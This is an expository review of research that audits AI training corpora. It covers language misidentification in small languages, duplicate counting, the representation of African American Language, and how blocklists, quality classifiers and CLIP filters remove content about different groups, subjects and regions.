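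Girrbach and colleagues accept most of this. They describe race as a social construct with no basis in genetic variation, and say that imposing arbitrary categories can do more harm than good. But they argue that models clearly pick up stereotypes about how people look, and that researchers cannot trace these to the data without labelling appearance. They report results only for groups and make no claims about any individual's identity.

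This is a good argument for measuring appearance, since an image model has no access to how people identify either. The argument is stronger for gender than for race, because observers mostly agree about perceived gender when a picture is clear but often disagree about race, in which case a person has no single perceived race to measure. A large difference between groups, such as the one for crime words, could remain despite a good deal of disagreement, but a small one, such as the 13% increase for South Asian people, might not.

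The labels can also do harm outside the study. For example, someone could use a list of photographs sorted by race to build a surveillance tool. Girrbach and colleagues release their gender and race labels only on request, to people who accept terms that forbid surveillance and profiling. But they planned to publish the written descriptions of each person openly. These often mention that someone is a woman or is wearing traditional Middle Eastern clothes, so anyone could recover many of the restricted labels by searching the text. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues included the image links in their supplementary files, with the estimated gender, age, race and emotion for every face.

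Girrbach and colleagues would prefer future image collections to let people describe themselves where possible. That could work for photographs that volunteers supply, but it is hardly practical for a web crawl, because the dataset's makers have no contact with the people in the pictures, most of whom do not know they are included.

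## Reading text samples by hand: languages and dialects

Researchers who want to know what a multilingual corpus contains have asked speakers of its languages to read small samples. A Slovak speaker, for example, can usually tell at a glance that a page is in Czech, or that it is a string of keywords meant to attract search engines, while software often misses both. Researchers have also used this method for dialects of English, although readers who recognise a dialect can still disagree about whether a text demeans its speakers.

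### A hundred lines per language

For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers who between them knew roughly 70 languages. The volunteers read up to 100 random lines from each of 205 language sections in five datasets. Two of the datasets, OSCAR and mC4 (the multilingual version of C4), hold ordinary text. The other three hold pairs of sentences that are supposed to be translations of each other. The volunteers marked each line as correct, in the wrong language, not language at all or, for the pairs, wrongly translated.

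In 15 of the 205 samples, no lines were correct, and in 87, fewer than half were. The team deliberately included the smallest sections of each dataset, so these numbers are not estimates for all languages. A sample of 100 lines has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to tell a mostly noisy section from a mostly usable one.

Much of the text labelled Shona in mC4 was in Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labelled Hawaiian was in Twi, a language of Ghana. One sentence pair wrongly matched an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as Britain's prime minister with a Dutch one naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. In a sixth dataset, 48 sections labelled as sign languages contained written text, mostly English or Spanish, probably because the original web pages had videos with sign-language interpreters.

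These problems are easy to miss in an overall average. The share of correct lines in mC4 was 72% when every language counted equally, but 93% when each counted in proportion to its size. Eight large European languages, which were nearly perfect, make up 63% of the lines, so someone who samples the whole dataset will rarely see a bad section.

Kreutzer and colleagues also tested whether readers needed to know the language. In one of the translation datasets, non-speakers agreed with speakers about whether a line was correct 79% of the time on average, ranging from 64% for Turkish to 96% for Bambara. The team considers this strong evidence that people who don't speak a language can usefully audit text in it. That seems right for gross errors such as rows of symbols. But the volunteers had no category for unnatural text in the right language, which is much harder for an outsider to spot.

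The audit was not fully independent, since two of its authors had helped build OSCAR, which got the highest average score. But the team published its labels, so others can check them.

### Why language identification fails for small languages

Dataset makers sort pages with a language identifier, a program that usually uses short runs of letters to pick the most likely language and gives a confidence score. Its errors do the most damage to small languages, because mislabelled pages from a large language can outnumber the correct ones. Suppose a crawl contains 1,000 pages in a small language and 10 million in a large, closely related one. An identifier that recognises every page in the small language and mislabels only 0.1% of the others will add 10,000 wrong pages to the 1,000 right ones. About 91% of the small language's corpus will then be in the wrong language, although the same program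 would score almost perfectly on a test with equal numbers of pages from each language.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) report in *FineWeb2* that text from a larger related language sometimes makes up more than 90% of a small language's corpus. Mislabeling also happens because a language identifier can only assign languages on its list. If Twi is not on the list, the identifier will label Twi pages as a similar-looking language.

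Kreutzer and colleagues filtered the noisiest sections of one dataset with a more advanced language identifier. The median share of correct text rose from 14% to 44%, but the filter also removed 77.5% of the correct text. In Lingala, the correct share rose from 8% to 80%, but only about 3,000 of 22,000 sentences remained.

FineWeb-2 set a separate confidence threshold for each language and compiled lists of words that are common in one language and rare in others. In roughly a third of about 1,900 languages, more than 10% of the documents contained none of the listed words. FineWeb-2 removed those documents unless the web address suggested that the page was in the language. When speakers checked three of the smaller languages, the share of correct documents had risen by almost 30% in some cases.

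A corpus can be in the right language and still be a poor sample of it. In 1,320 of FineWeb-2's 1,868 combinations of language and script, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Many languages have little else online. The language identifier may add to the imbalance, because the Bible is often the only clean text available for training it, so it may recognise biblical language best.

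### Checks of Slovak, Lombard and Somali

The word lists did not cover Slovak, which has a large and similar neighbour in Czech but did not exceed the 10% limit. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, audited the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb-2. An AI agent searched for suspicious groups of documents. A native speaker then read and labelled 255 documents, some from these groups and some chosen at random, without knowing which were which. A document counted as defective if it was junk or not mainly in Slovak.

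| Group | Share of Slovak corpus | Defective |
|---|---|---|
| Content farm on free web hosts | 5.32% | 14 of 19 |
| Adult spam (largest of three overlapping groups) | 0.39% | 16 of 19 |
| Suspected machine translations | 0.28% | 1 of 14 |
| Mixed Czech and Slovak | 0.17% | 17 of 21 |
| Czech labelled as Slovak | 0.12% | 9 of 17 |
| Random documents | | 2 of 25 |

The content farm, a network of machine-generated pages, had 1.4 million documents. Because they were long, they supplied 12.3% of the words in the Slovak corpus. They passed the filters because the language identifier gave them very high confidence scores for Slovak and they were not near-copies of one another. The Slovak speaker could see that many existed only to place links or keywords. The speaker also corrected the agent, which had wrongly flagged another group of documents as possible bad machine translations.

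The rates are rough because they depend on one reader, who received a clearer definition of "junk" partway through. Finding the farm also didn't require the agent. A random sample of 300 documents would contain about 16 of the farm's pages, and a language model shown only such a sample identified the farm too. The agent's advantage was that it could count the documents in each group.

HPLT, a European academic project, checks its own corpora. For the third version, native or fluent speakers inspected an average of 348 documents in each of 23 languages (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, *HPLT 3.0*, 2025). In 18 of these languages, the share of documents in the wrong language was almost certainly below 5%. But it was between 66% and 75% for Bosnian, where most of the text was Serbian, and between 19% and 31% for Asturian, where much of it was Spanish. In the project's earlier check of version 2,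 Asturian had the highest share, at 31%, followed by Scottish Gaelic at 11% (*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, 2025).

Readers were much less consistent about style. One of two Czech readers called 34% of the texts unnatural, and the other called only 1% unnatural. Oepen and colleagues attribute such differences partly to vague guidelines.

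The HPLT team could check only languages for which it had readers, and small languages are the least likely to have them. It did not check Lombard, which about 3.5 million people speak in northern Italy and southern Switzerland. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (Signoroni and Rychlý, 2026) used the method of Kreutzer and colleagues, with a native Lombard speaker reading 100 examples from each corpus. Only 12% of the HPLT 3.0 sample was usable, and much of the rest was in neighbouring languages such as Romansh and Piedmontese. In NLLB, which has 8.7 million supposed Lombard-English pairs, 1% of the sample was usable.

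In a third corpus, CulturaX, every example was in Lombard but only 7% were usable. Almost all the others were Wikipedia stubs about towns and transport stops that bots had written from templates. The auditors counted the first example of each template as correct and the repeats as boilerplate, so the 7% depends partly on that rule. They also found that the usable text across all these corpora was mostly in Western Lombard spelling, with almost nothing from the eastern varieties, an imbalance that a program would not detect if it only checked whether a text is Lombard.

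Most of the evidence for Somali comes from software. In *SomaliWeb v1*, Dahir (2026) built a new corpus partly from HPLT's second version and found that 17.3% of HPLT's "cleaned" Somali documents were exact duplicates. After removing duplicates and short texts, Dahir ran a repair program that changed at least one character in 56.1% of the remaining documents. Dahir describes these as garbled characters, but the program also straightens curly quotation marks by default, so some of the changes may have been harmless.

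Dahir also tested three language-identification programs on 40 Somali texts. The widely used fastText lid.176 recognised only three of them. GlotLID, which FineWeb-2 uses, mislabelled 11 as other African languages written in the Latin alphabet, such as Wolof and Kinyarwanda. The texts were probably harder than average, because every program scored below 80% on the whole test, even though it also included English and French.

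A native speaker read 20 documents from the finished Somali corpus and found all of them well formed. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if 13% of the corpus's documents were malformed, a random sample of 20 would have about a 6% chance of including none of them.

### Exact counting

A person who reads 100 documents will probably not notice that one of them appears a million times in the corpus. *What's In My Big Data?* finds such duplicates by computing a fingerprint of every document's text and counting how often each fingerprint occurs. In LAION-2B-en, 1.25 billion of the 2.32 billion captions had the same text as at least one other. The most common caption, "Front Cover", appeared about a million times and must often have belonged to different pictures. About half the documents in the text corpus RedPajama were also duplicates. The share was over 60% in The Pile, but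 its makers had repeated some sources on purpose.

Counting exact duplicates misses copies that differ by a single character. C4 had no exact duplicates because its makers had removed them. But the team noticed that unusually many documents had the same length, and found groups of pages made from templates, such as one for each number on a phone number lookup site.

The team also searched four corpora for questions from 82 benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. A model that has seen the questions in training may score well from memory. For 15 of the benchmarks, at least 5% of the test questions appeared in one or more of the corpora. RedPajama contained every question from COPA, a test of reasoning about cause and effect. A question counted as found if all its parts appeared somewhere in one document, with or without the answer, so some matches may not have helped a model. The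 search could not find reworded questions.

A poor search pattern can make even a precise count misleading, so the team read 100 matches for each kind of personal detail. The pattern for email addresses was right 99% of the time in C4, but only 7% of the apparent phone numbers in LAION-2B-en were real.

### African American Language in English corpora

Dialects are harder to detect than languages because dialects of the same language share most of their words. African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English with its own grammar, used by many but not all Black Americans and by some other people. In AAL, "He be driving" can mean that he drives regularly, and "He at home" needs no "is". In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) measured how much AAL appears in 12 mainly English corpora. They compared its treatment with that of White Mainstream English, their term for the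 variety associated with White Americans.

They used an existing classifier, built from Twitter posts, that estimates how closely a text resembles the language of different demographic groups. They counted a document as AAL if that was the classifier's most likely answer. These are some of the results:

| Corpus | Documents classed as AAL |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
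| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |

FineWeb-Edu has among the strictest filtering of these corpora and RedPajama-v2 has relatively little, which suggests that filtering removes AAL. The figure for RedPajama-v2 comes from a sample and has a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points. How the team calculated it is also unclear, because the document counts in the same table would give about 0.39%.

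Deas and colleagues conclude that African American Language (AAL) is underrepresented compared with the US population. This is probably true by any reasonable standard, because the shares are so low. But the population is only a rough guide to how much AAL to expect in written text, since many people who speak it at home write in mainstream English.

Three native AAL speakers with training in linguistics or computational linguistics then judged 1,054 of the texts the classifier had picked out from C4 and found that most had no identifiable features of AAL. The classifier was less accurate when it assigned higher probabilities. The readers found AAL features in 45% of the texts to which it gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms or of artists such as the rapper Lil Wayne.

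Weighting these results by the number of texts in each range gives about 42% with real AAL features. If that held for every text the classifier labelled as AAL, the true share in C4 would be nearer 0.03% than 0.07%. But the readers saw only texts with a probability of at least 0.5. C4 had about 60,000 of these, while the classifier labelled more than 280,000 texts as AAL. Nobody measured how much real AAL the classifier missed.

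### Who wrote the texts, and whether they stereotype

The readers thought that 51% of the C4 texts with features of African American Language (AAL) were unlikely to be by a native speaker. They believed that software had produced 70% of these. Others were posts by companies borrowing the style, such as one that told customers to "Ball out by clicking the link below", or forum posts that exaggerated it. The readers may have been too suspicious in some cases, since people in an earlier study judged 21% of human-written AAL texts to be unnatural or probably not human.

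Song lyrics are another source of distortion. About 12% of the C4 documents that the classifier labelled as AAL shared a run of at least eight tokens with a collection of hip hop lyrics. Some common phrases may match by chance, but the search also missed lyrics with different spellings. A model that learned AAL largely from lyrics and advertising would poorly reflect how people use it in conversation.

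The readers judged 28.9% of the AAL texts in C4 inappropriate for a language model to produce, and thought 24.5% reinforced stereotypes. These figures are much less reliable than those for language features. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between readers beyond chance, was 0.75 for whether a text had AAL features and 0.62 for whether a native speaker had written it. It was only 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotyping.

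The team had left both terms largely undefined to capture the readers' own views. Most texts had only one reader, so three other readers might have produced a very different percentage. The agreement scores are also uncertain, because each pair of readers made these judgments on only about 14 of the same texts.

### How automatic filters score AAL

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters that developers use, or have considered using, to select training text by language, toxicity or quality. They took equal numbers of AAL and White Mainstream English texts from RedPajama-v2 and put each filter's scores on a common scale. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave AAL texts lower scores on average, so they would be more likely to remove those texts. Two of the other three used Wikipedia as an example of good writing.

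The test has a serious weakness. The team chose the AAL texts with the same classifier, keeping only those with a probability of at least 0.8, but in C4 the readers had found AAL features in fewer than a third of the texts in that range. If the RedPajama-v2 sample was similar, many of its "AAL" texts were keyword lists, which a good filter should reject. The AAL texts were also shorter on average, and length may affect some filters.

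A second test used three groups of AAL texts: transcripts of conversations, hip hop lyrics, and tweets that the classifier had been designed to identify. The transcripts and lyrics were more reliable sources of AAL, so they avoided the classifier's false matches. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts highest, even though these contain AAL grammar, so slang and informal spelling may lower a text's score more than grammar does. But the test included no tweets, lyrics or conversations in White Mainstream English, so it cannot separate the effect of dialect from that of genre.

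Neither test shows how many AAL texts a filter would remove in practice, because that depends on the cut-off score. Even when two groups have different average scores, nearly all texts from both can pass a low cut-off, while a high cut-off could remove nearly all of one group and much less of the other.

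## Re-running the filters to see what they remove

To see how much a filter discards, auditors take data from before the filtering step, apply a published filter to it, and group the items by subject, region or the people they mention. They then compare pass rates, the share of each group's items that the filter keeps.

To re-run a filter, auditors need both the filter and the unfiltered data. Dodge and colleagues published a version of C4 processed with every step except the word blocklist, and CommonPool's creators deliberately left out the CLIP step. When developers have only described a filter, auditors have to rebuild it, and their copy may not behave exactly like the original.

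The pass rates determine how a filter changes the balance between two groups, A and B:

ratio after = ratio before × (pass rate of A / pass rate of B)

When a filter keeps more of one group than another, the same percentage-point gap changes the ratio between them much more if the filter is strict. Keeping 90% of one group and 80% of the other multiplies the ratio by 1.125, while keeping 20% and 10% doubles it.

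### The C4 blocklist

The word list that Google used for C4 was first made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. It includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs. Removing every page with a listed word cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of under 8%, but removed 21% of the tokens. The discarded pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, presumably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word.

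Dodge and colleagues used software to sort 100,000 of the discarded documents into 50 clusters. Sixteen of the clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. Some pages in those clusters may still have been abusive, so the remaining 69% of removals were not necessarily all mistakes.

The team also searched for 22 patterns that match words for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. Words for sexual orientations, including "heterosexual", were most strongly associated with removal, which suggests that the list catches discussion of sexuality in general. The team measured the association with pointwise mutual information, which ranks the terms but does not give a removal rate for each. In a sample of 50 discarded documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither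 offensive nor sexual. Some of these discussed same-sex marriage.

They found that the blocklist removed 42% of the documents that a classifier labelled African American English and 32% of those it labelled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. Deas and colleagues found that this kind of classifier often mistakes lists of search terms for African American English. Pornographic sites also use such lists, so some of the 42% may be spam. But the blocklist also contains a spelling of the N-word that some Black speakers use with each other inoffensively, so it does penalise the dialect directly. The gap is wide enough that part of it is probably real, but nobody has measured how much.

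### Which people the filters remove

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) applied C4's 2019 list and six other filters to English pages from the August 2024 crawl. They identified people named in the text, looked them up in the public database Wikidata, and sorted them by gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" group covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that six of the seven filters removed.

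| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Toxicity classifier used for The Pile | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as its model | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
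| Quality classifier, Reddit-linked pages as its model | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The first four filters, which developers use to remove harmful text, discarded women's names more often than men's. The seventh, Perspective, removed about 0.1% of every group. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that such filters systematically increase the underrepresentation of women.

The harm filters fairly consistently lowered women's share of mentions, but only by tiny amounts. C4's list reduced it from 21.5% to 21.2%. The quality classifiers had a larger effect in the opposite direction, and the one modelled on Reddit-linked pages would raise women's share to nearly 25%. The two researchers give this less weight because those classifiers do not detect harm, and the Wikipedia version kept over 90% of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged. But a developer who used both kinds of filter could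 easily end up with a larger share of women's names than the raw crawl had.

Among the Western women whose names the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. Other removals look accidental. One of the five most frequent matches for C4's list was "dick", which is also a man's name, and one of the most frequent matches for Hatebase was "married to".

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) had annotators judge 500 sentences sampled from Common Crawl to find out how many removals people would agree with. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of the content that four filters flagged. The sentences came from a set that mentions genders or regional origins, so the figure may be lower for flagged text in general.

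### A copy of GPT-3's filter

OpenAI trained a classifier for its 2020 language model GPT-3 to tell trusted texts from random web pages, then favoured web pages that resembled the trusted texts. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this classifier from OpenAI's description, using Wikipedia, a collection of books, and pages that Reddit users had linked to as the trusted texts. Their copy classified 91.7% of new documents correctly.

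The team then collected 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 American high schools and matched each school's location with census data to estimate the writers' backgrounds. For 968 of the schools, they fitted a regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the average score when the others stay the same. Scores run from 0 to 1, or 0 to 100 points.

The separate effects are small but add up. A doubling of local house prices, for example, goes with a rise of one point. Suppose one school has 2,000 pupils and is in a wholly urban county, where 60% of local adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. Another has 250 pupils and is in a wholly rural county, where 20% have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. The regression predicts a gap of about 14 points between them: 6.9 for the urban setting, 2.4 for education, 3.0 for house prices and 1.8 for size.

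Even so, the regression accounts for only 14% of the variation between schools, and what students write about seems to matter more. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length added nine points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by five. Students at richer schools may score higher partly because they write longer articles or more about politics, but the regression on schools does not separate these explanations.

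The study also measures articles' scores rather than how many would pass the filter. OpenAI sampled pages according to their scores, so a page with a low score could still be included. It is therefore unclear how many more articles from rural schools the original filter would have discarded.

The evidence that the score does not measure good writing is stronger. Gururangan and colleagues compared it with three other standards:

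- Articles from reliable and unreliable news sources got similar scores.
- For 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the correlation between the score and the examiners' mark was only 0.12. The essay question mattered far more, and answers to one about advertising scored 67 points above the baseline.
- Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than amateur fan fiction.

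### Ten filters on ten million websites

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used a broader sample than school newspapers. It covered 10.3 million English-language websites with an "about" page, where authors describe themselves. The researchers used that page to identify the site's subject, its country and, for individuals, the owner's occupation. They then applied ten filters to another page from each site.

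For the filters that give scores, the team usually tried two cut-offs, keeping only the top 10% of pages or removing only the bottom 10%. A filter that treated all subjects alike would keep 10% of each subject's pages at the first cut-off and remove 10% at the second. The table shows the subjects with the most extreme rates for four classifiers that differ only in their reference texts. Each subject is a group of sites, named by its most typical words.

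| Reference texts | Highest share kept at the strict cut-off | Highest share removed at the loose cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages | "news, media", 27% | "home, homes", 21% |
| Reddit-linked pages | "news, media", 32% | "estate, real", 20% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | "news, media", 28% | "blog, like", 21% |
| Wikipedia | "research, university", 26% | "service, cleaning", 22% |

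Choosing Wikipedia as the reference therefore keeps more pages about universities, while choosing Reddit's links keeps more news. The classifier with the mixed reference set kept 38% of pages by news correspondents at the strict cut-off and removed 33% of pages by home inspectors at the loose cut-off. All the quality filters that score pages also gave slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations.

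Nearly every filter removed organisations' pages more often than individuals', even within the same subject. Rules that DeepMind wrote for its model Gopher, for example, removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. The team had expected organisations to do better because they can pay editors. It also unexpectedly found no significant link between a country's economic output and its pages' scores.

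Regional gaps were clearest in the programs that check whether a page is in English. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Subject matter explains part of this gap, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites belonged to a low-scoring group about industrial equipment. But when Lucy and colleagues controlled for subject and length, Asian pages still had the lowest scores from all four language programs. Unfamiliar names of people and places can lower the score of a page written in English. Other pages mix languages, and a filter that scores the whole page can discard the English text along with the rest.

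The gaps are probably wider on the real web, because the team sampled only pages that had already passed a basic English test, which left out any English pages that failed it.

### The CLIP filter

The same questions apply to filtering pictures with CLIP. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) ran the CLIP filter on 12.8 million picture-caption pairs from CommonPool. Following a rule from the DataComp project, they kept the 30% of pairs (3.84 million) that CLIP scored as the closest matches.

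They first searched the captions for the identity terms that Dodge and colleagues had used. Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay", "bisexual" and "transgender" passed the filter much less often than those with other identity terms. This is surprising because the filter was not designed to detect offensive content, and CommonPool's makers had already filtered the dataset for sexual and toxic content.

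Leftover pornography may explain some of the low pass rate for words like "lesbian". The team found 211 sexually explicit captions from sites that Cloudflare classes as unsafe, and only 11 (5%) passed the CLIP filter, compared with 30% overall. If such captions often contain these words, they would lower the pass rate even if CLIP treated ordinary pictures of lesbian couples like any others. The team did not test this.

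To look at gender in the pictures, the team ran Amazon's Rekognition on 100,000 images and kept about 11,000 that showed exactly one face. Before the filter, there were 42.1% more images labelled male than female. After it, there were 63.9% more. The gap in pass rates was only 3.8 percentage points, which seems too small for such a change until one works out the rates themselves:

1.639 / 1.421 ≈ 1.153, so the male pass rate was about 1.153 times the female one.

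If the two rates also differ by 3.8 points, the female rate must be about 0.038 / 0.153, or 25%, and the male rate about 29%. The filter was discarding roughly three-quarters of the images, so a gap of a few points was large relative to the pass rates. If the pass rates had been 95% for male images and 91.2% for female images, the same gap would have raised the male surplus only from 42% to 48%. The actual increase can also be expressed as a rise in the male share of these images from 58.7% to 62.1%, which looks much smaller.

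The 3.8-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because its margin of error is about 1.7 points either way. The team also grouped the pictures with CLIP's own numbers, using a set of portraits whose subjects had stated their gender. This gave pass rates of 25% and 28%, a smaller gap that barely exceeds its margin of error.

Hong and colleagues call this pattern exclusion amplification. A group with fewer items in the raw data also has a lower pass rate, so filtering shrinks its share further. The pattern also held when faces were split by age. Female faces were more common and passed more often among people who looked younger than 20, while male faces were more common and passed more often among people who looked older. The pattern held less well for race. Images that CLIP grouped with White faces made up 66.8% of the total, but they passed less often than those it grouped with Black or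 Latino faces. Only the Asian group had a lower pass rate than the White group. Auditors should therefore check each attribute for exclusion amplification rather than assume it.

The effect on languages is larger and easier to explain. English captions made up 35.5% of a random sample, and 48% of them passed the filter. Since 30% of all captions passed, about 20% of those in other languages must have passed, raising English to about 57% of the filtered data. OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions, so the model is worse at matching other languages to pictures. LAION set a slightly lower minimum score for other languages, which may have reduced this effect in LAION-5B.

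Web addresses from non-Western countries also had low pass rates. When the team looked only at English text, the gap between Western and non-Western countries was smaller and appeared only in some comparisons, so language probably explains much of the overall gap.

The study's evidence on stereotypes is weaker. The team looked for common words whose captions passed more often when they also contained words for women, or words for men. Captions with "queen" and "girl" passed more often with words for women, and captions with "technology" and "career" with words for men. But the men's list also included "Texas" and "comfortable". The team reported the 20 widest gaps in each direction, among words that appeared in as few as 100 captions, and some wide gaps would appear by chance in any such search.

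### Classifiers for "educational" pages

Many developers now filter text as the makers of FineWeb-Edu did, with a classifier that predicts the grade a language model would give a page for educational value. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether presentation alone could change a page's grade. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation, not the information, and then scored both versions.

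FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave the original pages an average score of 1.19 out of 5 and the rewritten pages 1.49. Average scores from two similar Nvidia classifiers rose more, from about 1.2 to 1.6. In a second test, with 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, the rewritten pages had higher average scores than the originals in every area.

At the usual cut-off of 3, the rewriting got about 5% to 7% of pages past a filter that would have rejected the originals. FineWeb-Edu contains only about 9% of FineWeb's text, so letting in another 6% would make it roughly two-thirds larger.

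Some of the higher scores may be deserved. A clearly organised page is easier to learn from, and the rewriting model may have added or cut information despite its instructions. To check the grades, the two researchers asked people to rate 100 documents by the criteria the language model had used. On average, people graded them 0.77 points lower than the model had. But the researchers had picked documents for which rewriting changed the score most, so the gap may be smaller for typical pages.

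People could get their text into training data by rewriting it in an encyclopedic style, but pages by people who know a subject well and write about it informally may fall just below the cut-off.

### What these classifiers select

Developers often describe such filters as a way to find more text like their small set of trusted documents. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, by Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), shows that this is only partly right. Let *p*(ref) be how common a kind of document is in the trusted reference set, and *p*(web) how common it is in the crawl. An ideal classifier that had trained on equal numbers of each would give the score

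*s* = *p*(ref) / (*p*(ref) + *p*(web))

The ranking therefore depends on how common a kind of writing is in the reference set relative to the crawl. Suppose encyclopedia articles make up 10% of the reference set and 5% of the crawl, while solved physics problems make up 1% and 0.1%. The ratios are 2 and 10, so the physics problems rank higher, even though articles are ten times as common in the reference set. A kind of writing can also score low just because it is common on the web.

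The team tested this by training small language models on increasingly strict selections. With most reference sets, stricter filtering raised scores on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions. Beyond a certain point, however, the models got worse at predicting the reference texts, even as their test scores kept improving. The filtered data was becoming less like the reference set as a whole.

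Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the filters work largely by removing bad text, and that they favour the part of the reference set that looks least like ordinary web pages. In one experiment, the researchers built a reference set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it scored 50.1% on ARC-Easy, compared with 53.8% for a model trained on web text they selected using that set.

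The team also tested whether the classifier's score measures quality in general. If it did, training on high-scoring text should also help a model predict low-scoring text. This mostly held when the team created bad text by scrambling the words in some documents. It did not hold for the classifier's ranking, so the score seems to reflect differences in style and subject more than general quality.

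### The defence from benchmarks

The main defence of quality filters is that models trained on filtered text do better on benchmarks, and the evidence for this is good. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained four identical models on samples from different datasets and compared their average scores on five English tests. The best results came from FineWeb-Edu and from the top 10% of pages as ranked by the team's own classifier, and both beat unfiltered text. A developer could reasonably say that a filter's purpose is to produce a capable model, and that no dataset can represent everyone.

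Critics reply that the benchmarks favour the same material as the filters. Many of the usual benchmarks consist of school or university questions, so a filter that selects educational pages will tend to raise scores on them. Godey and colleagues cite earlier research finding that much of FineWeb-Edu's advantage comes from favouring subjects that the benchmarks also cover. Scores on such benchmarks would not reflect the loss of pages about fashion or home repairs, or of informal conversation.

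A more specific suspicion is that filters help because they pick out leaked copies of the test questions. To check how filters rank such copies, Godey and colleagues hid 35 questions with their answers among 99,965 FineWeb pages and ran four classifiers on the combined set. The classifier from DCLM, another open text project, placed every hidden question from two tests, MMLU and GSM8K, in its top 5%. Its makers had trained it to recognise model-written answers to instructions, as well as popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Both look a lot like solved exam questions.

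If a developer keeps only the top 5% of pages and all the leaked questions are among them, the questions become 20 times as common in what remains. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the questions highly, though less consistently. The team's own classifier, designed to judge general writing quality, did not raise their ranking much.

The experiment used only 25 questions from those two tests, in a tidy format that leaked copies on real websites may not share. Still, it shows how a filter could unintentionally increase leakage. The team also found exact copies of 24% of MMLU's questions in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model whose makers used the DCLM classifier, compared with 1% for the first OLMo. Some of these matches were generic phrases such as "Which of the following statements is true?", and the two datasets may differ in other ways.

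Leakage does not seem to fully explain the higher scores. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) tested a different filter on text from FineWeb-Edu and found that it beat random selection by 2.05 percentage points. Removing the 163 test questions that overlapped with the training text left the advantage at 2.10 points. The advantage also remained when the overlapping text was missing from the training data. This is good evidence against leakage for this one filter, but it does not refute the critics' broader argument, because a filter can select text that matches a test's subjects and vocabulary without containing any of its questions.

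### Unequal removal and unfair removal

Auditors who re-run a filter know exactly which items it removed, but they usually cannot tell whether it removed an item because the item mentions a particular group or because of something else that often appears with that group.

A filter can remove pages about one group far more often than pages about another, even if it treats otherwise identical pages the same way. As an invented example, suppose a filter removes 90% of pornographic pages and 5% of all others, no matter whom they mention. If 40% of the pages that mention lesbians are pornographic, but only 2% of those that mention Christians, the filter removes 39% of the first group and about 7% of the second. Hong and colleagues make a similar point about their own results. Websites about one group may tend to have better captions, which would raise that group's pass rate even if the filter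 had no bias.

Equal pass rates would not prove that a filter is fair. If one group's pages included twice as much spam as another's, an accurate filter should remove more of the first group's pages.

Auditors can narrow down the cause in a few ways. They can control for other differences, as Lucy and colleagues did with subject and length, or have people read what the filter discarded. The most direct way is to change one thing and score the item again, as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did with writing style. For identity terms, an auditor could take a page about a married couple, change only the words that show whether the couple is gay, and see whether the score changes. Testing the CLIP filter this way would also require matched photographs, because a changed caption would no longer fit the picture.

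The remedy depends on the cause. If leftover pornography explains the low pass rates for LGBTQ+ terms, a better pornography detector at an earlier stage would remove the right pages, and the developer could then relax the later filter. If CLIP gives lower scores to accurate captions of gay couples, the developer needs a different model. In either case, a group can lose most of its harmless pages, and whoever trains on the filtered data gets the same dataset. Removal is not always a loss to the people whose pages are removed, however. Lucy and colleagues point out that some authors would rather not have their work in training data.

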